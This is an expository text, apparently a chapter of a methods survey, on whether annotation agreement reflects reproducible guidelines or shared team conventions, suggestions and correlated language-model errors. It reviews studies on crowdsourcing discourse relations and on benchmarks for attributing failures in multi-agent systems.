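Annotators can also come to agree by looking at someone else's labels. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recorded small groups discussing chess puzzles by text chat and hired online annotators to answer three questions about every message. The questions were what the message did (for example, propose a move or ask for reasons), whether it expressed an opinion tentatively or firmly, and whether a similar message from an AI assistant would help the group.

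Fourteen candidates read the guidelines and labelled the same 34 messages. They then saw the reference labels and revised their own. The table shows how well the 12 candidates who were hired matched the reference labels before and after seeing them. The last column comes from a later check, in which the researchers had 12 of the 107 finished conversations labelled again, independently of the existing labels.

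| Question | Kappa before seeing the reference | Kappa after seeing it | Kappa in the later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the message does | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| Tentative or firm | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
| Useful from an AI assistant | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.884 | 0.749 |

Zhu and colleagues warn that the scores after revision measure how candidates responded to the reference, not agreement between independent annotators. The later check is a fairer measure of what training achieved, although it used different conversations and compared annotators' labels with each other instead of with the reference.

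The check also suggests that agreement lasts better when a label depends on a simple written rule. The label for tentative messages depends on words such as "maybe" and "I think", and agreement on it was as high on new conversations as it had been straight after annotators saw the answers. For usefulness, which takes more judgement, only about half of the gain in agreement remained. If the people who did the second labelling had been through the same training, some of that half could also come from understanding that the guidelines do not convey.

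The tweet project got a similar result with two validators, who saw the original annotators' labels and either chose the best analysis or wrote their own. The validators agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another. The study sensibly left the validators' votes out of its agreement scores.

### Agreement when annotators only repeat the task

Practice might raise agreement even if annotators never discuss particular items. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and teenagers. For each dialogue, they chose from 20 techniques, such as flattery or showing disappointment. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks,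 then the first 30 again.

All annotators received training at the start, and the researchers held a session to answer questions after the first 30 dialogues. They deliberately used no dialogues as examples in that session, so it could clarify the task without deciding how to label any particular dialogue.

Alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference well within what chance could produce. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. On average, the annotators kept only 65% of their labels for a technique in the second round. They also worked faster and felt more certain of their answers. Three weeks of practice did not raise agreement, which makes it less likely that practice alone explains the large gains in the projects with meetings, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

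Markiewicz and colleagues also measured how well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels, and found an average alpha of 0.442. This shows how much disagreement would remain even if everyone thought alike. Researchers rarely make this comparison. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported it.

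In the researchers' own experiment, 16 online annotators labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and did so again two weeks later. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed.

| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|
| Is a post offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is a text positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
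| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People agreed with themselves more than with others on every task, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose annotator A would call a post offensive 90% of the time and annotator B would do so 60% of the time. A gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and B with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, for an average of 0.67. A and B give the same answer as each other with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

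This holds for any number of labels. If A gives label k with probability pₖ and B gives it with probability qₖ, then:

average self-agreement − agreement between A and B = ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The right-hand side cannot be negative. So as long as annotators' habits stay the same and they do not remember their earlier answers, they cannot be expected to agree with one another more than with themselves. If they do agree more with one another, something has probably shifted their answers in the same direction between the two rounds.

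### Two annotators who grew alike

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 for completely objective to 100 for completely subjective. Their scores correlated moderately, at 0.525 to 0.627, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, including 220 for which one of the three original scores had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two.

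On these 250 texts, the two annotators' original scores correlated below 0.25. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but each annotator's new scores correlated at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier ones. Gailit and colleagues report no discussion between the rounds. They did not tell the annotators that most of the texts were disputed, and both annotators said afterwards that they did not remember their earlier scores.

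Part of the explanation must be regression to the mean, caused by how the researchers chose the texts. If they choose texts because the original scores were far apart, they get many on which an annotator made a mistake or gave an uncharacteristic score. These errors weaken every correlation that involves the original scores, including the correlation between an annotator's original and new scores. The new scores contain only the usual number of errors, so they will match each other better even if neither annotator has changed how they score.

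A fourth annotator's scores help test whether the two returning annotators agreed more the second time only because they made fewer accidental errors. The fourth annotator rated all 1,000 texts under the original conditions, and these scores played no part in choosing the 250. If fewer accidental errors were the only reason, the fourth annotator's scores should have matched the returning annotators' new scores about as well as those matched each other. The correlations were only 0.420 and 0.403, far below the 0.678 between the returning annotators. The fourth annotator was often unsure, but not generally erratic. Across all 1,000 texts, the fourth annotator's scores had correlations of 0.627 to 0.675 with those of the original three, at least as high as the original three had with one another.

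The two returning annotators therefore seem to have come to share something that the newcomer lacked, apparently without talking. This may be because they rated the disputed texts in a single batch, while the newcomer saw them scattered among hundreds of others. One annotator recalled looking for signs of objectivity after reading several subjective texts in a row. If both returning annotators adjusted to the batch in this way, their agreement would rise for a reason not written in any guidelines, and banning discussion would not prevent it.

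### Adding a newcomer to a team

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* comes closer to testing whether agreement built through discussion extends to a new annotator. Psychologists judged whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma about mental illness, and they settled their disagreements through discussion after each round. In the second round, all three experienced annotators gave the same answer for 61.7% of 120 texts. In the third, a doctoral student who was new to the task replaced one of them, and three-way agreement fell to 39.3% of 150 texts.

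The decline in agreement came from the pairs that included the newcomer. The two annotators who took part in both rounds agreed with each other on 68.3% of the texts in the second round and 69.3% in the third. The third round also had different texts and a new written rule for deciding when stigma was present. These changes could also have contributed to the decline, but they did not make the task harder for the two returning annotators.

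The decline looks more serious on some agreement scores than on others. The study reports AC1, but its pairwise figures are enough to work out how many texts each annotator labelled as stigmatising and then calculate alpha.

| Annotators | Round | Same answer | AC1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two who stayed | 2 | 68.3% | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| The two who stayed | 3 | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| First of them with the experienced colleague | 2 | 70.0% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
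| First of them with the newcomer | 3 | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Second of them with the experienced colleague | 2 | 85.0% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Second of them with the newcomer | 3 | 55.3% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| All three | 2 | 61.7% | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| All three | 3 | 39.3% | 0.22 | 0.16 |

AC1 for the whole team fell by 0.40, but alpha fell by only 0.05. In the second round most answers were "no stigma", and AC1 is far higher than alpha when one label dominates. The experienced annotators' agreement was already low when measured by alpha. Judging by the figures, they had labelled 34%, 9% and 18% of the texts as stigmatising, so even they hadn't settled on a common threshold.

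When the newcomer disagreed with the other two annotators, it was almost always by seeing stigma where they did not. The newcomer labelled two thirds of the texts as stigmatising, compared with 30% and 25% for the other two. In the comparison with the stricter of those two, a returning annotator, the newcomer alone saw stigma in 65 texts and the returning annotator alone saw it in 2. Earlier discussions may have taught the team how strong a remark must be to count as stigmatising, and the guidelines may have failed to pass that on. The newcomer could also just have been unusually quick to see stigma.

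The final stage of the tweet project shows why one newcomer isn't enough to determine whether new annotators reproduce the labels. The five annotators, who did not include the careless student from the earlier stage, attended the same introduction to argumentation theory and went through the guidelines together. An expert gave them feedback on a practice batch. They all labelled one set of 186 tweets and discussed it, and the guidelines were then fixed. Different groups of three labelled the remaining batches.

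| Annotators | Alpha for each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.693, 0.753 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.324, 0.381, 0.544 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.218, 0.280 |

The study attributes the differences to who was in each group. The tweets that all five labelled support this, because annotators 1, 2 and 3 also agreed best on those. Group membership can't be the only cause, since alpha for annotators 2, 3 and 4 varied by 0.22 between batches. Still, some annotators disagreed a great deal even though all five had the same guidelines, training and discussion. If annotator 5 had joined late, a researcher might easily have concluded that the others shared unwritten rules from their meetings.

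None of these projects had a completely new team repeat the work. The comparison of eye-specialist panels comes closest, but those panels used an established scale. For labels that a project invents, the evidence on new annotators comes from a few individuals, whose results are worrying but have several possible explanations.

### Why before-and-after scores cannot identify the cause

When a team discusses its disagreements and then agrees more, at least four things may have happened. The team may have improved the guidelines. Its members may have formed unwritten habits. They may have become more careful or more familiar with the task, as they would have by practising alone. Or the later items may have been easier.

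Using comparable items throughout would rule out the last explanation, and having one group practise without discussion would show the effect of practice. But better guidelines and unwritten habits can raise agreement within a team by the same amount, as in the two-team model, so distinguishing between them requires testing with new annotators.

A suitable experiment would run as follows:

1. Researchers recruit annotators from one population and assign them at random to teams of three. All teams start with the same guidelines.
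2. Half of the teams discuss each practice batch and revise their guidelines together. In the other half, members never communicate. They send written questions and suggestions to an editor, who revises the guidelines for them. Both kinds of team practise for equally long.
3. Each team's guidelines are then final. Its members label a new set of items alone, and every team labels the same set.
4. Fresh annotators from the same population label that set alone, some with the starting guidelines and others with the final guidelines of one team. They receive any training that the team has documented, and nothing else.

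The results might look like this invented example:

| Kappa between | Talking teams | Silent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh annotators with the starting guidelines | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fresh annotators with a team's final guidelines | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Members of the team | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Members of talking teams agree more than members of silent teams by 0.12. Fresh annotators agree only 0.03 more when they use the talking teams' guidelines than when they use the silent teams', so discussion improved the guidelines a little. Members of talking teams agree more than the fresh annotators who use their guidelines by 0.13. The same gap for silent teams is 0.04, which reflects practice. The other 0.09 of the talking teams' gap comes from discussion and is limited to the people who took part. A researcher who looked only at the talking teams would have seen agreement rise from 0.60 to 0.86 and might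 have credited the whole rise to better guidelines.

Researchers should use the same data for two more comparisons. They should compare the fresh annotators' labels with the team's, because fresh annotators might agree with one another on a reading that the team never intended. They should also check whether separate teams that discuss their labels agree with one another. If they do, unwritten habits do little harm.

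Krippendorff's objection to discussion would be stronger if members of teams that discussed their labels still agreed far more than new annotators did, and if the teams disagreed with one another. If new annotators agreed nearly as well, teams that discuss and rewrite their guidelines, as Oortwijn and colleagues recommend, could claim that their agreement is reproducible. The result may well differ between tasks. Detailed criteria were enough for the strangers hired by Röttger and colleagues to agree fairly well on hate speech, so written rules can sometimes give annotators most of what they need.

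The experiment would need many teams, because each team's discussions produce only one set of guidelines and habits. If one team of three labeled thousands of items, the figure would be precise for that team but would not show whether other teams would behave the same way. Each set of guidelines would also need several new annotators, because one unusually lenient person could otherwise determine the result. The teams would not have to meet in person, since Chen and colleagues' annotators held their discussions by online text chat.

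## Whether separate, untrained annotators solve the problem

Riezler proposed hiring naive annotators online. They should lack the experts' theory and, because they normally never meet, a team's unwritten rules. Linguists have used such annotators on a large scale to label discourse relations, the links in meaning between neighbouring pieces of text.

In "John missed the bus. He was late to work", the second sentence gives the result of the first, although no word such as "therefore" marks the relation. Other relations include contrast, concession and instantiation, in which one sentence gives an example of what the other says. Untrained people find it hard to choose from a list of such terms. In an early project with Japanese texts, online annotators chose from such a list, but according to *QADiscourse* (2020) their labels were worse than those of experts.

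### Asking for a connecting word

Scholman and Demberg (2017), in *Crowdsourcing discourse interpretations*, replaced the terms with a question that any fluent reader can answer. They showed annotators two neighbouring pieces of text from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked them to drag the best of eight connecting phrases, each standing for one relation, into the gap between them. Between 12 and 14 annotators judged each item with the surrounding sentences visible, and other annotators judged it without them. The table shows how often the most popular choice matched the experts' label.

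| Relation | Phrases that stood for it | With surrounding text | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | because, as a result | 91% | 95% |
| Concession | even though, nevertheless | 85% | 79% |
| Instantiation | as an illustration | 54% | 46% |
| Contrast | by contrast | 53% | 58% |
| Conjunction | in addition | 52% | 35% |
| Specification | more specifically | 25% | 20% |

For each type of relation, the two groups chose the phrases in similar proportions, with no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence of reproducibility because the groups shared little except the instructions, although they differed on some individual items.

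The naive annotators' agreement with experts is harder to interpret. Two teams of experts had labelled these texts under different theories, one for the Penn Discourse Treebank and one for the RST Discourse Treebank. For cause, concession, contrast and conjunction, Scholman and Demberg used only items on which both teams agreed, and these were probably easier to label. The teams disagreed about most of the instantiation and specification items, so low agreement with experts on those items is only weak evidence against the naive annotators.

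Eight phrases cannot cover every relation, so Yung, Scholman and Demberg (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Discourse Relation Annotations by a Two-Step Connective Insertion Task*, let annotators type any phrase they liked. If the phrase was ambiguous, a second screen offered up to ten clearer ones. For example, someone who typed "however" chose among "even though", "despite this" and "on the contrary". The researchers had listed the relations that each of 800 phrases can express. A program used this list to find the relations that both of the annotator's phrases can express, which left a single relation in 87% of cases.

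On 215 items that Yung and colleagues had not selected for expert agreement, the relation most annotators chose matched the Penn label 44% of the time, while the RST experts' label matched it 40% of the time. The majority choice of a dozen untrained annotators therefore agreed with one team of experts about as often as another team of experts did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the RST team, because its labels had to be converted from a different theory.

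Despite the overall figure, the naive annotators' majority label matched the Penn label on none of the instantiations, while the RST labels matched on 47% of them. Most of these items contained quotations, and it was unclear whether the relation concerned what someone said or the fact that they said it.

Early confidence in untrained annotators owed much to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, which found that such annotators agreed well with experts on several language tasks. In *All that glitters*, Borin (2022) looked up who those experts were. The original publications describe some of them as linguistics students, some as undergraduates who spoke English natively, and some only as "annotators". Some of the agreement may therefore have been between two groups of non-specialists.

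### Different questions, different labels

Researchers can translate the same theory into different everyday tasks. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) compares the connecting-word task with one in which annotators use one sentence to write a question that the other answers. If the first sentence reports Caesar's assassination and the second a series of civil wars, an annotator might ask what the result of the assassination was. Annotators choose the question's opening words from a list, and those words determine the relation.

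In each task, ten annotators labelled each of about 1,200 items. Pyatkin and colleagues kept every relation that at least two of the ten had chosen, which averaged just over two per item. The two tasks shared at least one relation for 88% of the items but produced the same full set for only 6%. The first measure is lenient, since each task had more than one chance to match, and the second is strict. They conclude that both tasks are valid but that each pushes annotators towards certain relations.

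Some of the differences came directly from the wording each task offered. In speeches from the European Parliament, 36% of the relations labelled as conjunction in the question task were labelled as result in the connecting-word task. Annotators in the connecting-word task often chose "considering this", which introduces a conclusion that the speaker draws. The question task had no question opening with that meaning.

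The labels from each task also matched the experts' labels better on the kind of text the designers had used to develop that task. On Wikipedia articles, 89% of items in the question task and 85% in the connecting-word task shared at least one relation with the experts' labels. On newspaper text, the figures were 49% and 57%. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest that the designers' choice of texts may explain this. If so, the designers' experience affected the labels that inexperienced annotators produced.

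A much smaller change in the task can matter too. In *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, Yung and Demberg (2024) had all of the roughly 6,500 items in a collection labelled with the two-step task relabelled. This time annotators chose directly from 28 phrases instead of typing one first.

| | Typing first | Choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of annotators who chose an item's most popular relation | 51% | 40% |
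| Average number of different relations per item | 4.3 | 6.3 |

When the ten or so answers for each item were combined into one label, the labels from the two versions matched on only 42.5% of items. The change of annotators cannot fully explain this, because 91 people took part in both rounds and their own labels shifted in the same way.

People who type freely tend to think of common words such as "and", whereas people who choose from a list also see less obvious options. In one passage from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Ford Prefect hears a groan and then sees a shape by the light of a match. The typing task led to the label "conjunction", while the list led to "precedence" (one event comes before the other). Annotators who used lists in German, French and Czech also arrived at precedence.

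The typing task's higher agreement may only show that the same few words occur to everyone first, so a researcher who preferred that task because of its agreement score could be mistaken. The second round also had less quality control, which could explain part of its lower agreement.

For labels to be reproducible, the written guidelines have to include the exact task. A second team can probably obtain similar labels if it receives the screens, the phrases and the bank. If it receives only the definitions of the relations and designs its own task, it may not, even if no annotators on either team have ever spoken to one another.

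### What naive annotators can still have in common

Some theoretical distinctions have no everyday equivalent. Annotators in the study by Yung and colleagues never chose 6 of the 33 available relations. One was the relation in which the example comes before the general statement, for which English has no usual connecting phrase. The question task handles this case better because annotators can ask what illustrates the general statement. Neither task separates a cause in the world from a speaker's reason for believing something, so Pyatkin and colleagues merged those two categories.

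Borin objects more broadly that labelling parts of speech, sentence structure or word senses is expert analysis, comparable to a medical diagnosis, and relies on intuition that no manual can fully replace. Judging whether a remark is offensive, by contrast, requires only an ordinary speaker. Borin argues that naive annotators following a manual that was explicit and clear but false would agree with one another on the wrong labels.

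This is a convincing reply to the idea that agreement among naive annotators shows a theory to be sound. Borin's alternative is less convincing. Borin suggests that one expert may often be enough if different pairs of experts would disagree about the same items, but an expert's private conventions can't be detected from that expert's labels alone.

Naive annotators can also misread an item in the same way without meeting. Readers readily see one event as the cause of another, especially when they read quickly, and Yung and colleagues found that their annotators used the cause label too often. In the question task, one item described Mr Dursley leaving the house and then getting into the car. Most annotators began their question with "After what", which reverses the order of events, probably because they were thinking of "What did he do after he left?" Shared mistakes like these raise agreement,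 and hiring more naive annotators will not remove them.

The researchers' theory can return by several routes as well:

- **Through the mapping.** Annotators choose words, but the researchers decide which relation each word expresses.
- **Through the answers on offer.** An annotator who types "and" and then picks "so" from the second list counts as having seen a cause. Yung and colleagues acknowledge that the list itself may have suggested it.
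- **Through recruitment.** Candidates for both of the tasks that Pyatkin and colleagues compared first labelled a trial text, received immediate feedback, and had to get at least half of it right. The annotators were untrained in the theory, but the researchers had selected them partly for agreeing with its experts.

If a program classifies relations by predicting which connecting phrase would fit and then looking that phrase up in the same bank, the mapping can bring back circularity in Riezler's strict sense, as the negation test could.

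### Suggestions from a program

In many projects, a program labels the items first and annotators correct its output. The Penn Treebank team, which was adding grammatical labels to a collection of English texts, tested this practice in 1993. Annotators who marked each word's part of speech from scratch disagreed on 7.2% of words, while those who corrected a program's output disagreed on 3.5%. The team concluded that correction was faster and gave better labels. But annotators can also agree because they overlooked the same mistake in the program's output.

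In the earlier model of borderline items, shared suggestions can raise kappa from 0.60 to 0.856 even if annotators never talk. Suppose all annotators see the same suggestions for 100 items, 40 of them borderline. The suggestions are right on the 60 clear items. On a borderline item, each annotator accepts the suggestion 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the final label matches the suggestion with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This has the same effect on kappa as a convention that annotators follow 90% of the time.

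The program's score rises as well. It matches 80% of the labels from someone who works without suggestions: the 60 clear items and half of the 40 borderline ones. It matches 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 96% of the labels from someone who saw its suggestions, although the program has not changed. A second team would reproduce these labels if it saw the same suggestions, so new annotators can reveal the problem only if they work without the suggestions.

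Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured the effect with two parsers, programs that work out which word in a sentence depends on which. They used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch and another reviewed them, while two other students each reviewed the output of one parser. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. This gave each sentence three sets of reference labels. The table shows the share of words for which each parser got both the link and its type right.

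| Reference labels made by reviewing | Score of Turbo parser | Score of RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A student's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the human-based labels, but each scored higher than the other against labels that began as its own output. Each also scored higher against labels that began as the other's output than against the human-based ones, which suggests that reviewers accepted some answers that both parsers gave.

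A fifth student then ranked the three versions wherever they differed, without knowing where they came from, and preferred the human-based label in 57% to 64% of cases. That preference was 74% to 85% when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but 52% to 58% when both parsers had given the approved answer. The answers that parsers shared were thus nearly as good as the human-based ones. The human-based labels also came from reviewing a first draft, and reviewers may have missed errors in it. Some of each parser's gain on the other's labels may therefore be deserved, but the advantage each parser had on its own labels is much harder to justify.

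Berzak and colleagues also tried review without a common source. Two students each labelled the same 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and a different reviewer corrected each version. Agreement on links and their types rose from 88.3% to 90.3%. Review can therefore remove mistakes while keeping the two versions separate, although these students had trained together and met weekly for months.

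The evidence from specialists is mixed. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) asked experts in medicine and teaching to mark reasoning steps, such as forming a hypothesis or weighing evidence, in students' written diagnoses. Some received suggestions from a moderately accurate neural network, and the others received none.

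In teaching, the two pairs of experts had agreed about equally well before the experiment, with alphas of 0.64 and 0.65. Afterwards, alpha was 0.75 for the pair with suggestions and 0.69 for the pair without. In medicine, alpha was only slightly higher with suggestions (0.66) than without (0.63) once the researchers left out a phase in which one expert's labels deviated greatly. The group with suggestions had already been 0.02 ahead. In both fields, experts who saw suggestions agreed more closely with the network's labels, by about 0.1 on the same scale.

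Schulz and colleagues consider this bias negligible, because an expert with suggestions agreed with one without as well as two experts without suggestions agreed with each other. But the teaching figures could also mean that the bias matters. Alpha between the two pairs was 0.68, so the suggestions raised agreement among the experts who saw them but not their agreement with those who did not. If the suggestions had mainly prevented mistakes, both kinds of agreement should have risen. However, each group had only two experts, so the difference could reflect the individuals.

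### Suggestions from language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how language models' suggested labels influenced 410 online annotators who worked alone. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, either without help or with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, both now old models.

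| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |

All five annotators were most likely to give GPT-4's label when the screen had already highlighted it. People found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. They did not work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing several annotators the same suggestions inevitably raises agreement scores.

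GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about New Yorkers from the annotations. Without them, the majority of annotators marked 4 excerpts as showing that people based vaccine decisions on data. With them, the majority marked 19.

Some of the new labels may have been correct. With 20 labels, annotators can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion draws attention to it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports such a case, in which a model's answer pointed to a clue that an Italian speaker was vegetarian: the speaker had complained that something didn't look vegetarian. In that project, annotators gave their own answer before they saw the model's. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent correct labels, so their experiment cannot separate useful reminders from undue influence, and neither can a model's score on labels it helped to produce.

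### When annotators are models, or consult one

Online annotators can also ask a language model for answers without telling the researchers, and an agreement score may not reveal it. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one human annotator at a time with a model and recalculated alpha. For film ratings, alpha changed so little that a statistical test found the model equivalent to a person. The test could not establish equivalence for a political fact-checking dataset.

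Annotators who consult the same AI model share a source, even if each appears to work alone. Suppose half of a large group does this in the earlier example, where annotators who guess on borderline items have a kappa of 0.60. In a quarter of all pairs, both people then copy the same answers and agree perfectly. This raises the average kappa to 0.70, although the annotators have not talked to each other and the guidelines have not improved.

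Hiring several different models helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides from its size *n* and the average correlation ρ between its members' errors:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of these shared errors, the models labelled a pair a contradiction when the reference label was different.

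*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of models and instructions for labelling products, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so choosing models from different companies helps, but not much. As a panel grows, the number of independent votes it is worth approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Even an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.36 would therefore be worth fewer than three votes.

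These calculations treat one label as correct. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead compared 32 models with the full distribution of human answers on three language tasks. The models' combined answers were about as far from that distribution as the answers of a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would be. Such a panel of models is a poor substitute for a crowd if the aim is to record how opinions vary.

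Better models may not solve this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and this rate was higher for more accurate models. More accurate models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to find by comparing their answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the worst case, in which models share a mistake and apply it consistently, so their answers contain no contradiction that could expose it.

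*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic grader agreed with each other more than with human labels. Shared training and overly literal reading could explain this, but the instructions may also be at fault if they omitted conventions that the human annotators followed. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

### What naivety and separation each secure

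Using untrained annotators and keeping annotators separate are different safeguards. Chen and colleagues hired untrained annotators who discussed their answers in pairs, and experts can label alone. Using untrained annotators ensures that the task doesn't require training in the theory, which makes it easy to recruit a second group and check whether the labels are reproducible. When annotators work separately, their agreement can't come from conventions they worked out in conversation.

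Neither separating annotators nor leaving them untrained makes their errors independent, because people who have never met can still share reading habits, a list of answers or a model's suggestions. These influences are harder to detect than a team's private conventions, which a second team can expose. If the second team sees the same screen with the same suggestions, it may repeat the first team's mistakes along with its correct labels. To find those mistakes, researchers have to change the source of the suggestions as well as the annotators, as Berzak and colleagues did when they compared labels that started from the output of two parsers and from a student's annotations.

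## What discussed labels do to benchmark scores

A benchmark is a set of items with reference labels, and a model's score is usually the share of its answers that match those labels. Because models can learn an annotation team's unwritten conventions, the ranking of two models can reverse when a different team supplies the labels.

The earlier two-team example has 60 clear items, 40 borderline ones, and two teams, A and B, whose conventions match on half of the borderline items. Model X labels 95% of the clear items correctly and has learned team A's conventions, perhaps because team A also labelled its training data. Model Y labels every clear item correctly and guesses on the borderline ones.

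| | Clear items matched | Borderline items matched, team A | Score against team A | Borderline items matched, team B | Score against team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 57 | 40 | 97 | 20 | 77 |
| Model Y | 60 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Model X scores 17 points higher than model Y on team A's labels and 3 points lower on team B's, although neither model has changed. Y is also the better model on every item whose label the guidelines determine.

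X doesn't need to know the conventions perfectly. If it follows them on a share r of the borderline items, it scores 57 + 40r against team A, which is more than 80 once r exceeds 57.5%. A model that is only slightly better than chance at imitating a team can therefore overtake one that makes no mistakes on clear items. In general, for a borderline share b and an accuracy c on clear items:

score against the team whose conventions the model learned = (1 − b)c + br

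average score against a separate team = (1 − b)c + b/2

The difference, b(r − ½), is the part of the score that does not carry over to another team's labels. It matters most where many items are borderline, as in datasets about why AI agents fail.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Many AI systems consist of several language-model agents with different roles. For example, an orchestrator may plan the work and instruct other agents to browse the web or open files. When the system gives a wrong answer, its developers want to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can identify both. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems. The reference label for each failure is the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would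 have turned the failure into a success.

Three experts chose the labels in three rounds. They first divided the logs among themselves, and each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. Next they discussed the uncertain labels until everyone was persuaded, deliberately avoiding a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed and relabelled any case that seemed inconsistent. Because only one expert labelled each log in the first round, this procedure can't produce an agreement score for the whole dataset.

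*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the experts' guidelines as allowing for "some subjectivity". If several agents made mistakes, annotators chose the agent with the most serious one, and if no agent made an obvious mistake, they chose one anyway. The formal definition, however, assigns the label to the earliest decisive error, whichever agent made it. When a small early error and a more serious later one were both decisive, the definition and the guidelines lead to different steps, and an annotator would have to know which one the team preferred.

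In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used almost the same three rounds to annotate TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failures. They report an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, and they rightly calculated both from the labels annotators gave before discussion. But these annotators also divided the logs among themselves, so the figures may cover only some of the 220 failures.

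TraceElephant defines the failure step differently, as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. TraceElephant's rule assigns the failure to the checker, while Who&When's assigns it to the agent that invented the fact, because correcting that step would have saved the task. Both rules are reasonable, and they need not mislead anyone because both are written down. But a team with vaguer guidelines could settle on either rule in discussion, and a model that had learned one would lose points under the other.

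### Relabelling the same failures

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and judged the reference label uncertain for 14. In 7 of these, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. In 9, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error, and in 5, more than one agent could be blamed. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

The choice can be hard, as in one log where the system made four attempts to find something on a website. The reference label is a step in the first attempt, where the browsing agent was told to scroll to the bottom of a page and did not. In the second attempt, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a year in a calendar that had no control for selecting one, and the agent clicked on something unrelated.

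Ma and colleagues then compared how often two models, both now old, chose the reference step. The last row of the table combines their two groups of cases.

| Cases | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 with an uncertain label | 24% | 7% |
| 15 with a more certain label | 44% | 53% |
| All 29 | 34% | 31% |

GPT-4o is ahead overall, but GPT-5 is ahead on the cases whose labels the reviewers trusted. This reversal is like the one in the invented example, but it may well be chance. Each model answered every case three times, so GPT-5's lead on those 15 cases amounts to about four answers out of 45. One sentence in the appendix reports the opposite, higher accuracy on the uncertain cases, which appears to be a slip.

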